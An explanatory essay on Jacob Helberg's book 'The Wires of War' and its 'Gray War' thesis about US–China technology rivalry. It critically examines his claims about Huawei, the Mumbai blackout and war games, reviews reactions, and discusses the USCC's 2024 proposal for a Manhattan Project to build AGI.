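# Jacob Helberg's "The Wires of War" and the US–China technology "Gray War"

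## Helberg's case that the United States and China are already at war through technology

In the 2021 book *The Wires of War: Technology and the Global Struggle for Power*, American technology policy specialist Jacob Helberg argues that the world's democracies and autocracies are already at war with each other. In his view, they fight this war through phones, apps, cables and factories rather than with armies, and the United States and China are the main parties. Helberg has since taken the argument into government, first as a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, and then as an under secretary of state.

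The book grew out of Helberg's job at Google, where he led internal policy work against disinformation and foreign interference from 2016 to 2020. In 2017 the company discovered that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian operation in St. Petersburg that ran fake accounts to sway American voters, had bought Google ads. Many employees were horrified that a Russian state-backed group was using Google's services, according to Axios' *Book* (2021), and Helberg wrote that the work there gradually became "defined less by dreamy optimism and more by something darker."

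Helberg finished a master's degree in cybersecurity risk and strategy at New York University in 2020. Avid Reader Press, an imprint of Simon & Schuster, published the book on October 12, 2021. That month he was a senior adviser to Stanford's geopolitics and technology program and held an adjunct fellowship at a Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, according to Stanford FSI's *BOOK TALK* (2021). He recalled in NYU's *Student Profile* that when he was writing, before the pandemic, he still had to argue that China was a hostile adversary. By publication, he thought most observers accepted it.

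### What the Gray War is

The gray zone is the range of hostile acts between states that stay below the threshold of open armed conflict. It includes stealing a rival's industrial designs, squeezing a supply chain and flooding a country's social media with fake accounts, but not a missile strike. For NATO members, Article 5 of the alliance's treaty gives the threshold a legal form by treating an attack on one member as an attack on all. Helberg's chapter on winning the war opens at NATO's cyber defense center in Tallinn, Estonia, according to Macabe, a reader whose blog post, also titled *The Wires of War*, goes through the book's last two chapters.

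"Gray War" is Helberg's term for the worldwide struggle between democracies and autocracies, which both sides fight mainly through technology in the gray zone. His description of the two sides varies a little. The book's prologue sets democracy against autocracy as kinds of government, while *The Wires of War*, a short essay for the Next Big Idea Club that shares the book's title, describes a struggle between "U.S.-led democracies and China-led autocracies", two camps that each have a leader. The difference affects his evidence because much of what Helberg saw at Google was Russian, and Russian trolls count as an attack by China's side only if there is such a side and China leads it.

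Helberg's account of how the conflict began involves several autocracies, not only China. In the 2000s Western policymakers expected the internet and trade to open up countries like China and Russia. During the Arab Spring of 2011, protesters in Cairo's Tahrir Square organized on social media and broadcast to the world. *The Wires of War* (West, 2025), a summary of Helberg's argument written for the Asian Century Institute, calls this a "super-wakeup call" for authoritarian governments. They set about controlling the internet at home and also started using it against the democracies whose example they feared.

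### Why states would fight this way

Helberg's argument begins with trade. The large economies depend on each other so heavily that an open war between them would be ruinous, so the most powerful states have avoided direct military conflict. But their quarrels remain, and a state that wants to weaken a rival needs a way to do so without starting an open war.

Helberg draws on Hans Morgenthau, a leading twentieth-century theorist of international relations, who argued that a country with only high-yield nuclear weapons can impose its will on another only by threatening to destroy it totally. That threat may deter an invasion, but it will not win a dispute over a trade route or a telecoms contract.

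Civilian technology is close to the opposite case. Helberg calls artificial intelligence, 5G (the current generation of mobile networks) and drones dual-use technologies because companies build them for ordinary customers, but states can also use them against an adversary. Such an attack can have large effects and is much harder to trace than a conventional one. The attacker can deny involvement and the victim has trouble justifying retaliation, so attacking carries less risk. Governments can therefore use these tools every day, and Helberg says they do. He uses the term "usability-destructiveness paradox" to mean that the more destructive a weapon is, the less readily a state can rationally use it.

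Helberg uses the label inconsistently. In an interview with Sean Speer of the Canadian outlet The Hub, he described dual-use technologies as a way for governments to *overcome* the paradox, which makes the paradox an obstacle rather than the thing he is reporting. More importantly, the idea conflates two reasons why a weapon might be usable, that it does little physical damage and that nobody can prove who used it. A disinformation campaign under false names has both properties. A national 5G network installed by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, has only the first, since everybody knows who installed it and only a later misuse of it would be deniable. Drones can plainly kill people, so even the first does not always apply to them. The underlying point, that states reach for tools they can use with few consequences for themselves, still holds, but it is less precise than the word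 "paradox" suggests.

### "We're not playing tennis"

Most American officials and scholars would have called these facts strategic competition, and nothing so far shows that "war" is the right word. Helberg gives two kinds of reason for calling them war instead.

Helberg's historical argument is that war and peace have always been a spectrum. He reminded Speer that George Orwell defined a cold war as a "peace that is no peace", and that the Spanish writer Don Juan Manuel had described something similar some six hundred years earlier. On this view, cold wars are fairly normal, and the useful question is whether the world is in *a* cold war, not whether it is reliving *the* Cold War. West adds, as Helberg himself stresses, that the American and Chinese economies are deeply entangled, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union had few economic ties.

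The practical reason matters more to Helberg's case. Countries can tolerate losing a competition. If Japan and Germany sell more cars than American manufacturers, Helberg told a Fortune conference in late 2021, "it's not the end of the world". Mashayekhi (2021), in *‘We’re talking about a war’*, quotes his contrast with China: "We're not playing tennis; we're talking about a war." Helberg called it a war because China uses every tool it has. In a war, a nation reorders all its priorities around winning and accepts short-term sacrifices. Helberg told Speer that people who will not say "war" will not make those sacrifices.

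This argument is about how the word "war" would affect American politics. It could be right about that and still leave open whether the facts amount to a war. Helberg does argue that the survival of democracy is at stake and that China is using every available tool, but a reader who doubts either claim will not be persuaded by hearing that the word is motivating. He also writes that the democracies "have been losing ground", but Stephen Ward, a cybersecurity investor on the same Fortune panel, thought the US government had done "an amazing job" considering that it plays by rules its opponents ignore and spends most of its time on defense.

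### The front end: what people see

Helberg divides the war into two fronts, which he names with terms from software engineering. The front end is the internet's software layer, meaning everything people see on their screens, such as apps, news and social media. The back end is the physical layer underneath, including phones, cables, satellites and 5G networks. The publisher, Simon & Schuster (2021), says the front-end fight started primarily with Russia and increasingly includes China and Iran.

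The Internet Research Agency is the book's main Russian case. On the night of the 2016 US election its trolls drank champagne and congratulated themselves on having "made America great", in a passage that Kirkus Reviews' *The Wires of War* quotes. (That they celebrated is not evidence that they changed the result.)

Helberg adds to the familiar story by describing how censorship has changed. Governments used to censor information by banning a newspaper or blocking a website. On a newsfeed, an item's reach depends on whether it is "up or down", because few people scroll far, and a government can exploit this.

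Firehosing means posting so much material on a topic that it drowns out everything else on that topic. Suppose activists post evidence of an abuse, and a government's accounts respond with thousands of posts using the same keywords. The evidence is still online, but ordinary users will not find it. Helberg counts this as suppression, and it works even in countries where the government doing it has no legal power to ban anything.

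In information laundering, a government publishes its own story and artificially boosts it, hoping that the platform's tendency to favor viral material will carry a fringe claim into mainstream discussion. The aim is promotion, but every story that rises pushes others down, so the two tactics overlap in their effects.

Old-style censorship continues. West describes Chinese rules that make internet companies remove Winnie the Pooh, whom users compare to Xi Jinping, and maps that show Taiwan as independent. He estimates that between two and three million people monitor and censor the Chinese internet.

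The book discusses artificial intelligence mostly here. Helberg explains how advances in AI, data collection and "deepfakes" (synthetic video or audio of real people) could make campaigns like Russia's more disruptive and harder to spot, according to Publishers Weekly's *The Wires of War*. In the essay, he lists AI with 5G and drones and gives it no more weight than other dual-use technologies. He treats it as a tool that a government uses on another government's citizens, and he worries more about the hardware.

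### The back end: what the screen runs on

The back-end fight, over hardware, is largely with China, since only China and the United States have the companies and expertise to be major players. Helberg thinks this front is the more dangerous one because whoever controls the hardware can reach whatever runs on it. He writes, in a passage quoted by Kirkus Reviews, that Chinese manufacturers make "a staggering 90 percent of the world's mobile phones".

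Helberg's central example is Huawei. China's government subsidized the company, by $75 billion according to an estimate he attributes to the CIA. Foreign observers at first thought the motive was commercial. Helberg argues that the subsidies help Huawei win contracts but also give Beijing leverage over a company that depends on them. Under what he calls civil-military fusion, the Chinese doctrine of binding private companies to the state's purposes, a network supplier can become an instrument of the state.

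Helberg next turns to access, citing a risk assessment that KPN, a large Dutch telecoms carrier, commissioned in 2010 and that stayed confidential for about a decade. On Helberg's reading, it showed that Huawei could have unrestricted access to everything on the network, including the conversations and telephone numbers of political leaders and intelligence officers. An assessment of this kind concerns what a supplier could do, and whether Huawei ever did it is contested.

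Helberg then moves from access to control, arguing that a government that controls the hardware can read, block or alter data. He borrows a thought experiment from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, in which a foreign adversary knows the full medical and personal history of every politician, judge and journalist in a country, including their affairs and corrupt dealings. Such an adversary would hardly need to invade. Helberg concludes that political control now depends on "wires in the ground" as well as boots on the ground.

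Helberg's evidence gets weaker as the argument proceeds. He supports the claim about subsidies with a figure and the claim about access with a document. For the last and most important step, from knowing a country's secrets to running its politics, he offers only Harari's hypothetical. The idea isn't absurd, since blackmail is an old technique, but Helberg's essay gives no example of a country that China has come to control this way.

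Helberg extends his argument from networks within a country to the undersea cables between countries. These cables carry as much as 98 percent of the world's data, according to Sean Durns in The National Interest's *Can China Compromise America’s Undersea Cables?*, which draws heavily on the book. Helberg writes that Huawei Marine, then a subsidiary of Huawei, took on roughly ninety projects over a decade to build or modernize undersea cables, including some that connect to key American allies. Huawei sold the subsidiary in 2020 to another Chinese firm, Hengtong Group, which Durns says has ties to China's military. Helberg also cites cases of internet traffic taking an unexplained route through China, including a 2016 incident involving communications between the United States and a bank in Milan. He again concludes only that data on such a route "could be compromised" and passed to Beijing.

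### The future the book warns of

Helberg expects that if the autocracies win, the internet will be built to serve autocracy. He sees the beginnings of this in the "techno-bloc" that China is assembling, especially in Africa, by supplying countries with network infrastructure and with camera systems for watching their own people. In his view, as more countries run on Chinese equipment and rules, the world divides again into spheres of influence like those of the twentieth century, this time defined by hardware and software.

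Countries inside such a sphere, or dependent on it, can be coerced. Helberg told Speer, for example, that during the pandemic China used its hold on supply chains to decide who would get ventilators, masks and hand sanitizer. He expects the dependence to become more lopsided. Xi Jinping's policy of "dual circulation", which Helberg reads as a new name for autarky, is meant to let China make and consume its goods at home. That could leave the United States dependent on a China that no longer needs it.

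In the prologue, Helberg warns that the United States could face a sudden "AOL moment". Millions of Americans first went online through AOL in the 1990s, but the company lost its dominance within a few years. Helberg fears that the United States, which built most of the internet and wrote most of its rules, could go the same way. This fits a little awkwardly with his view, as West reports it, that the story of irreversible American decline is Chinese propaganda, which Beijing spreads to persuade Americans that resistance is pointless. Presumably he thinks decline is possible but avoidable, and he does tell democracies to approach the problem "from a place of confidence".

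The prologue's scenario gives a direction and an endpoint but no dated sequence of events in which one move leads to the next, and the rest of the book does not appear to supply one. The contents list in Perlego's *The Wires of War* (2021) has a prologue, an introduction, seven chapters and an epilogue, and none of the titles refers to an imagined war. The closest is chapter 4, "The Future of National Sovereignty Is Tech, Not Troops", which is a thesis. Macabe's account of chapters 6 and 7 includes a plan for winning and a call to rebuild industry and education, but no fictional episode.

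On the eve of publication, Helberg said that the Gray War "could actually turn into a hot war", and he cited a warning from Taiwan's defense minister that China could attempt a full-scale invasion of the island as soon as 2025. He also discussed Taiwan on the Village Global Podcast and in The Realignment's *Jacob Helberg*, an episode about US-China relations "through the lens of a potential conflict over Taiwan". An invasion is one way the Gray War might escalate, but it is not the future that the book is mainly about. The book's central warning is hard to test, because Helberg names no year by which the spheres of influence should have formed and an "AOL moment" can only be recognized afterward.

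### What Helberg wants done

Nearly every remedy depends on cooperation between the technology industry and the federal government, which was often lacking in 2021. Helberg told NYU that China has civil-military fusion, while "We have civil-military confusion." He blames much of this on culture. Members of Congress are mostly lawyers, and the median senator was 63, while the median Google employee was 31. Companies think in terms of users, not citizens. Microsoft had called itself a neutral "digital Switzerland", and Google had withdrawn from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Helberg asked Speer to imagine General Motors telling Washington on the eve of the Second World War that building weapons was against its principles.

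He also thinks neutrality is becoming impossible in practice. A global company that follows Chinese law may have to censor speech and secretly hand over users' data, while French or American law requires it to protect them. Helberg calls trying to do both "one company, two systems". He concedes some obstacles to closer cooperation. Privacy law limits what companies can give the government, and antitrust law discourages them from sharing information with each other. He sees more promise in government purchasing, which can shift whole markets.

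Abroad, Helberg wants democracies to form a techno-bloc to match China's. It would use trade policy and alliances to keep the internet free, secure and running on equipment that no autocracy controls. That requires a Western alternative to Huawei's 5G and much more technical aid to developing countries, which may otherwise take the Chinese offer. The bloc could also impose "cyber sanctions," which would restrict access to technologies and platforms that hostile governments control, both as a penalty for bad behavior and as protection.

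At home, Helberg argues, Washington should not allow the Chinese Communist Party to control critical digital infrastructure "in whole or in part". Agencies would decide company by company, and the courts could overrule them. He argues that this spares small startups the cost of compliance, because any company able to threaten national security is almost by definition large. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States already screens foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. According to Axios, Helberg also proposes a similar review of what American companies do overseas.

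The most expensive remedy is to bring manufacturing back. Helberg recounts a 2011 dinner where Barack Obama asked Steve Jobs what it would take to make iPhones in the United States, and Jobs replied, "Those jobs aren't coming back." *In the New Cold War, Deindustrialization Means Disarmament* (2020), a Foreign Policy article published the year before the book, opens with the same anecdote. Helberg's thesis is also that deindustrialization means disarmament, because a country that cannot make its own phones and network equipment has to trust whoever does.

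Helberg answered the objection that robots have taken the factory jobs anyway by saying that China still had 133 million manufacturing workers and that nobody had yet fully automated the making of a shirt. He also mistakenly told Speer that the iPhone was made in Elk Grove, California, as recently as 2000. The iPhone came out in 2007, and Apple's Elk Grove plant had made computers. The new industry would need new workers, so the book's last full chapter, "A 'Sputnik' Moment", calls for overhauling education on the scale of the American response to the Soviet satellite of 1957.

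Re-industrialization is also in tension with Helberg's starting premise. If economic integration has kept the great powers from open war, then disentangling the American economy from China's removes some of that restraint. Helberg replied to Speer that decoupling is "already a reality", because China is racing to do it whatever Washington decides. That is a reason for the United States not to remain dependent on China after China has stopped depending on it, but it leaves open what would deter a war once neither side needs the other.

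## What reviewers and sceptics answered, and how the book's claims have held up

Reviewers mostly accepted Helberg's warning about China and Russia but disagreed with him about what it means for Americans. Book Marks, Literary Hub's review aggregator, lists two favorable reviews and one pan and rates the book "Mixed".

Kirkus Reviews found Helberg's evidence "unnervingly convincing" and thought him "entirely correct" that the United States must overhaul science and engineering education. Publishers Weekly called the book an "often harrowing wake-up call" and liked the proposed compact of democracies, but was less persuaded that breaking up the big technology companies would endanger national security.

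Joseph C. Sternberg panned the book in The Wall Street Journal. In the excerpts that Book Marks reprints, he agrees that hostile governments use the internet as a battlefield, and he calls Helberg's account of their methods "comprehensive, if often jumbled". But he found little new in the book, and was annoyed because he thought a former senior manager at Google should have had something to tell. He complained of Helberg's "caginess" about what tech companies know of foreign operations and how they respond. He also thought the book ignored the harm that Americans do to themselves.

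Two weeks into Russia's war in Ukraine, Datta (2022) reviewed the book for India's Business Standard in *The 'Gray War' combat zone* and called its predictions prescient. Datta pointed out that cyberattacks had crippled communications and power grids in Georgia and Ukraine before Russia took military action there. That fits Helberg's account of how states use technology, but the invasion fits less well, because Russia had plenty of deniable tools and chose tanks and missiles instead. Helberg's premise still holds in its narrow form, since he claimed only that the most powerful states avoid fighting each other directly.

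Politicians from both parties also praised the book. Simon & Schuster lists the Democrats Bill Clinton, Ro Khanna and Cory Booker and the Republican Michael McCaul, along with the foreign policy writers Robert Kagan and Hal Brands. These are promotional endorsements rather than reviews, so they don't show that anyone had checked the book's warning, but they are decent evidence that it appealed across party lines in 2021.

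### Whether "war" is a useful word

Van Jackson, a professor of international relations in Wellington, and Michael Brenes, a historian at Yale, reject the whole approach. In their book *The Rivalry Peril*, which they discussed with Lawfare, they argue that great-power competition threatens peace and weakens democracy. They want a less aggressive American policy and see a destructive rivalry with China as a choice.

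The word "war" heightens their worry. If Washington treats a Huawei contract in Kenya as a battle, any compromise over it becomes a defeat, and Beijing has reason to read American countermeasures as preparation for something worse. Bateman and Hooper (2026), in a Carnegie Endowment discussion of how a war over Taiwan might unfold, call such a war "catastrophic for all sides and the world", so even a small increase in its likelihood would matter.

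Other skeptics think the danger is real but inflated. Martin Libicki, a cybersecurity scholar at the US Naval Academy, wrote in 2016 that cybersecurity was a three-star problem "hyped into a four-star problem". The reviewer who quotes him in The Christian Science Monitor's *'The Darkening Web' warns of destruction through cyber means* (2017) found this odd, because a cyberattack had cut power to a quarter of a million Ukrainians in the winter of 2015.

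Herman observes in *A Measure Short of War Review* that governments have tried for centuries to demoralize and defeat their enemies without fighting them. Helberg uses this kind of history to show that war and peace lie on a spectrum, but it also supports an objection to calling subversion war. If subversion is ordinary statecraft, then most powerful states have nearly always been at war by this definition, and the word no longer marks anything unusual.

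Helberg would probably reply that Washington doesn't get to choose alone. By his account, China was subsidizing, spying and censoring while Americans still called it a partner, and gentler language would not have stopped it. He also claims that this is a cold war, which by definition the main parties don't fight openly.

Helberg could find some support in war-gaming research. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war gaming at the Hoover Institution, expected players to respond to cyberattacks as they would to conventional weapons, but found that they did not, according to the cybersecurity podcast *Mic Drop*. If leaders tend to hold back after a cyberattack, Helberg can call that complacency and argue that a stronger word would correct it. Jackson and Brenes could answer that this restraint keeps gray-zone conflict from becoming open war.

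The disagreement is about how much China's behavior depends on America's. If Beijing would act the same way regardless, calling the rivalry a war does little harm and may help raise money for factories. But if Beijing is partly reacting to Washington, the term helps bring about the conflict it describes.

### Whether the main danger is foreign

Sternberg wrote that a worthwhile book on the gray war might consider how "we often wage such a war on ourselves". Even the admiring Kirkus review contains an example of this. Someone who suspects that illegal immigrants started the summer's forest fires can search for "forest fires" and "immigrants" and find many people who agree, even if no foreign government has promoted the idea.

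Datta made a similar point about India, which is on the democratic side of Helberg's divide. He thought Pegasus, spyware that an Israeli company sells to governments, showed which way his own government leaned, and he noted that Indian law gives the state sweeping power to collect private data. John West, whose 2025 review for the Asian Century Institute otherwise accepts Helberg's thesis, worried that American hostility to immigration would undermine Silicon Valley, which relies heavily on migrants educated in the United States. West also counts Saudi Arabia among the major players in online influence operations. Saudi Arabia is an autocracy but a longtime American partner, so it fits awkwardly in a "China-led" camp.

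The best evidence on Helberg's main Russian case supports Sternberg. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) matched survey answers from American Twitter users to the Internet Research Agency posts in their feeds during the 2016 campaign. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and the researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting. The study covers only Twitter, and it can't rule out effects from Russia's hacking and leaking of Democratic emails. But its findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that trolls were a major force in the election.

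Helberg's case is stronger on hardware. Americans can mislead each other on Facebook without foreign help, but control of hardware can let a foreign government tap a prime minister's phone. Voters and courts also have some power over domestic abuses but none over a foreign intelligence service.

### National assets or interested parties

Helberg's argument against breaking up the big technology companies is strongest on scale. If regulators split up an American company, the resulting companies may each have less money for research and for security teams like the one he worked with at Google, while Beijing keeps supporting its national champions.

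Sternberg answered that Helberg's recommendations amount to "trust us elites more", which is a lot to ask when Helberg won't say what Google knew. West adds that the largest companies sometimes act as "quasi-sovereigns" that have their own foreign policies and negotiate directly with governments, which is one reason people want to break them up. Mashayekhi reports that at the Fortune panel where Helberg defended the word "war", Lori Esposito Murray of the Committee for Economic Development said Washington's security officials had understood the problem, but the private technology sector had largely been slow to see it.

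Telecom equipment is the hardest case for Helberg's view. *The Huawei Moment*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that American companies' preference for short-term profit held back research on network hardware, where a new generation takes 10 to 15 years. Google's size did not give the United States a rival to Huawei. So the companies may be assets on the front end, but their interests and the country's diverged on the back end, where Helberg thinks the danger is greatest. He partly concedes this by asking the government to vet what American companies do abroad.

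### The Mumbai blackout

Helberg writes that a Chinese cyberattack blacked out an Indian city of 20 million people, one of his examples of what a gray-zone attack can do. The city is Mumbai, and the evidence doesn't support the claim.

At 10:02 on the morning of October 12, 2020, the Mumbai region lost its connection to the national grid, and nearly all the power plants inside the region then tripped. Trains had power again within two hours, but full supply did not return until 1:00 the next morning. India's Ministry of Power's *Power Blackout in Mumbai* (2021), an answer to a question in parliament, gives this timeline and lists an expert committee's recommendations, such as better protection systems and a better scheme for running Mumbai separately from the grid. The answer does not mention a cyberattack.

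Four months later, *China-Linked Group RedEcho Targets the Indian Power Sector Amid Heightened Border Tensions* (2021), a report by the security company Recorded Future, identified suspected intrusions at ten Indian power organizations, including four of the five regional centers that balance the grid. Chinese and Indian troops had fought a deadly border clash in June 2020. The New York Times reporters Sanger and Schmall covered the clash, the malware and the blackout in a "city of 20 million people" in one story, with a headline saying the blackout "now looks like a warning". Recorded Future was more careful and wrote that the alleged link between the malware and the outage "remains unsubstantiated".

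Indian officials then contradicted each other. The Quint's *Maharashtra minister Nitin Raut speaks in assembly* (2021) reports that Raut, the energy minister of the state that includes Mumbai, told its assembly the outage was a cyberattack, citing the state police's cyber unit. R. K. Singh, the national power minister, blamed human error. Deccan Herald's *Mumbai power outage due to human error not cyber attack* (2021) quotes him as saying that two teams had investigated and one had found real cyberattacks unrelated to the blackout. He also said India had no evidence that China was behind them. The Free Press Journal's *Mumbai power outage* quotes him dating the attempted intrusion to November, a month after the blackout.

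Both ministers had motives for their explanations. Singh was blaming the people who run the state's transmission system, which gave Raut a reason to prefer sabotage, while Singh's government had just negotiated a pullback at the border, which gave him a reason to reject it. But Recorded Future, the company that discovered the intrusions, would not connect them to the outage, and Helberg needed much more evidence to state the connection as fact. He could soundly have reported the company's judgment that the grid centers offered little worth stealing and that the intruders may have been securing access for later use.

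### The $75 billion for Huawei

Helberg credits the CIA with the figure of $75 billion in subsidies to Huawei. It matches the figure in *State Support Helped Fuel Huawei’s Global Rise*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Yap (2019), who calculated it from public records and never mentions the CIA. Unless the agency separately arrived at the same total, Helberg attributed a newspaper's estimate to American intelligence.

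"Subsidy" is also the wrong word for most of the money. Yap wrote that Huawei had *access* to as much as $75 billion in state support:

| Kind of support | Amount |
|---|---|
| Loans, credit lines and other support from state lenders | about $46 billion |
| Tax savings, 2008–2018 | up to $25 billion |
| Discounts on land | about $2 billion |
| Grants since 2008 | $1.6 billion |

The Wall Street Journal's companion note, *How the Journal Calculated Huawei’s State Support* (2019), explains that the total counts loans at face value, which is not the same as a subsidy. If a bank lends $100 at 3 percent when the normal rate is 6, the subsidy is the $3 a year the borrower saves. More than $30 billion of the $46 billion was credit for Huawei's customers, at about half of China's benchmark rate. If the customers had borrowed all of it, they would have saved around $900 million a year. Huawei said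 they had seldom used more than a tenth of the largest credit line.

Huawei called the investigation "false information and poor reasoning" and threatened to sue, according to SiliconANGLE's *Huawei slams report that China's government subsidized its global rise* (2019). It also argued that other technology companies could claim the same tax breaks. The remaining $29 billion or so is still a lot of help, and Huawei's grants over five years were 17 times the size of Nokia's.

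Yap's example from Pakistan better illustrates Helberg's political point. China's Export-Import Bank offered to lend the government $124.7 million for a surveillance system in Islamabad and to waive most of the interest, on condition that it chose Huawei. Pakistan agreed and skipped competitive bidding.

### What the Dutch assessment found

Helberg's claim about KPN is better supported. The Dutch carrier was considering having Huawei take over all management of the Chinese equipment in its mobile network, and it asked the consulting firm Capgemini to assess the risks. De Volkskrant obtained the 2010 report in 2021. According to Computer Weekly's *Reports raise alarm over Huawei access to Dutch networks*, Capgemini found that six Huawei technicians worked at KPN's headquarters on the core of a network with 6.5 million subscribers. It also found that Huawei staff could listen to any call, from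 the building or from China, and could see which numbers the authorities were tapping. Capgemini concluded that this broke Huawei's agreements with KPN.

KPN replied that no supplier had unauthorized or unlimited access. In City A.M.'s *Huawei and Dutch telecoms firm hit back over spying report*, KPN added that Capgemini had analyzed risks but had not established that Huawei monitored anyone, and that KPN had "never observed" Huawei taking customer information. KPN also said the report was one reason it decided against full outsourcing. Huawei denied any spying.

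The defense that eavesdropping was "never observed" is weak here. According to The Conversation's *Huawei's ability to eavesdrop on Dutch mobile users is a wake-up call*, nobody kept records of when Huawei staff listened in, so KPN couldn't establish how often it happened. In 2021, there was no evidence that anyone had used the access.

Some evidence has appeared since, though it concerns a different system. In a later book, the de Volkskrant journalist Huib Modderkolk wrote that two employees of the Dutch intelligence service had told him about a case involving Telfort, a KPN subsidiary. The service had found Telfort customer data in the hands of a Chinese hacker group, then discovered that Huawei had access to the same data. One of the employees called it the most demonstrable case of Huawei espionage at the time, according to VPNGids' *Huawei accessed personal data via server room at KPN*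 (2024). The sources are anonymous, and both companies deny it. Helberg's claim that Huawei *could* reach everything is well supported, but his claim that it did so for Beijing is supported only by some testimony, with no public proof.

### Losing every war game

Helberg also repeats a claim that the United States loses almost every war game against China. The claim had some basis when he was writing, because RAND Corporation analysts who ran such games for the Pentagon had publicly said much the same. It is no longer a fair summary. For a 2023 report, the Center for Strategic and International Studies simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. China failed in most of the runs, although the United States typically lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft.

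A war game's tally of wins and losses depends heavily on its scenario. Jeffrey Michaels and Michael Williams designed a Taiwan game around the war that China plans to win, which may differ from the one Americans expect. In *The War China Wins* (War on the Rocks, 2025), they discuss the possibility that Beijing never invades. Simulated invasions are also poor evidence about the Gray War, which Helberg says both sides fight below the threshold of invasion.

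### The two fronts since 2021

Huawei has survived the American campaign against it. It is the world's largest provider of 5G networks and is well placed to lead on 6G, according to Foreign Affairs (2025), and it makes more than $100 billion a year, according to Phenomenal World (2025). But Britain has told its carriers to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by 2027, the Netherlands has kept the company out of the core of its 5G network, and KPN chose Ericsson of Sweden for its own. This looks much like the world Helberg predicted, with countries dividing according to whose hardware they trust.

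The most serious known breach of American networks complicates Helberg's explanation of the danger. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency announced that hackers working for China had broken into several American telecom companies. The hackers stole call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. That is close to what Capgemini feared in the Netherlands, but Huawei had not built these networks. American and allied agencies said in August 2025 that the hackers had exploited publicly known flaws in network equipment, including routers made by the American company Cisco. Helberg was right that the networks are worth fighting over, but buying equipment from a friendly country is not enough to protect them if operators don't install security updates.

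On the front end, AI has so far increased the quantity of propaganda more than its persuasiveness. Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a Russia-linked website that posed as an American news outlet and began using OpenAI's models to write its articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in an experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. Firehosing works by drowning out other material, so a government that uses it mainly needs to produce large amounts of content easily.

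## The proposal for a Manhattan Project to build AGI

*The Wires of War* treats AI as one of several dual-use technologies. Three years later, Helberg signed a report to Congress whose first recommendation was a crash program to build AI at least as capable as any human.

The report came from the USCC, which Congress created in October 2000, the month it granted China permanent normal trade relations. The commission reports every year on how trade with China affects American national security, but it can only advise. Each party's leader in each chamber chooses three of its 12 members. Helberg joined in 2023 as an appointee of Kevin McCarthy, the House Republican leader. By late 2024 he was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military and intelligence agencies.

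### What the commission asked for

The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), published on November 19, made 32 recommendations and singled out ten as especially important. The first of the ten asked Congress to set up and pay for a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The report defined AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than human capabilities" in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

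The commission recommended that Congress give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", and the funding to go with it, for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Federal agencies mostly run on annual budgets, so a multiyear contract would let a company build a data center knowing it will still have a customer when the center opens. The commission also recommended that Congress direct the secretary of defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating.

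A DX rating is the highest priority the Pentagon can attach to an order. Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, most military orders carry a lower rating, DO. A supplier that cannot deliver everything on time must fill DO orders before ordinary commercial ones, and DX orders before both. If a factory owes transformers to a city utility, an Army base and a DX-rated data center, the data center gets its transformers first, even if the utility ordered a year earlier.

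The Pentagon normally reserves the rating for a few programs. In 2007, it gave one to the mine-resistant trucks it was rushing to Iraq. "Items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" is a far broader category that could cover chips, servers, cooling equipment and gas turbines. Priority is useful only if most other orders lack it, and the recommendation does not define the ecosystem's limits or specify which weapons programs should wait.

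All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. They voted on the whole document, so some may have had doubts about the AGI proposal that weren't serious enough to make them oppose the report.

### Who proposed it

Michael Kuiken, a commissioner and former national security adviser to Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, appears to have originated the proposal. In February 2025 he told Axios what he had said to the other commissioners "when I put this idea on the table". Helberg defended the proposal in public. On the day of publication, Tong's *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* quoted him as saying that "China is racing towards AGI" and that the United States must take it "extremely seriously".

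Others had already made the comparison. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would eventually run an AGI project. A month later, The Washington Post reported that allies of Donald Trump had drafted an executive order to launch "Manhattan Projects" for military technology.

### What carries over from the book

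Much of the proposal resembles arguments in *The Wires of War*. Helberg called the rivalry a war on the grounds that a nation at war reorders its priorities, and a DX rating literally does this. He also argues in the book that Washington and the technology industry should work together, and that government purchasing is a promising way to do it. Kuiken similarly described the AGI program as contracts with AI companies, whose details the commission "sort of left" to the executive branch. Helberg's argument to Tong, that countries "first to exploit periods of rapid technological change" can often shift the balance of power, is similar to his fear in the book of an "AOL moment".

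The focus on AGI is new. In a 2021 interview, Helberg called the hype about automation a little overblown, since he was arguing for bringing home factories that would need human workers. Nobody in that interview discussed automation on the scale of AGI, a system that would beat the sharpest human minds at every task.

The nuclear comparison is also hard to reconcile with the book's theory of conflict. Helberg had argued that states fight through phones and cables because nuclear weapons are too destructive to use. Calling for a Manhattan Project for AGI implies that one technology could decide the contest. He may have changed his mind as AI improved, which would be reasonable, but the proposal would then need a separate justification.

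That argument has four premises:

1. AGI is near enough to justify a crash program.
2. The first country to have it gains a lasting advantage.
3. China is racing to get it first.
4. A state program would get the United States there sooner, without unacceptable risk.

### Is AGI near?

The commission hardly argued this in 2024. The journalist Garrison Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He also found mistakes that suggest nobody with technical knowledge checked the draft. The report refers to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and calls OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". These mistakes are embarrassing, but the commission could still be right about where the technology is going.

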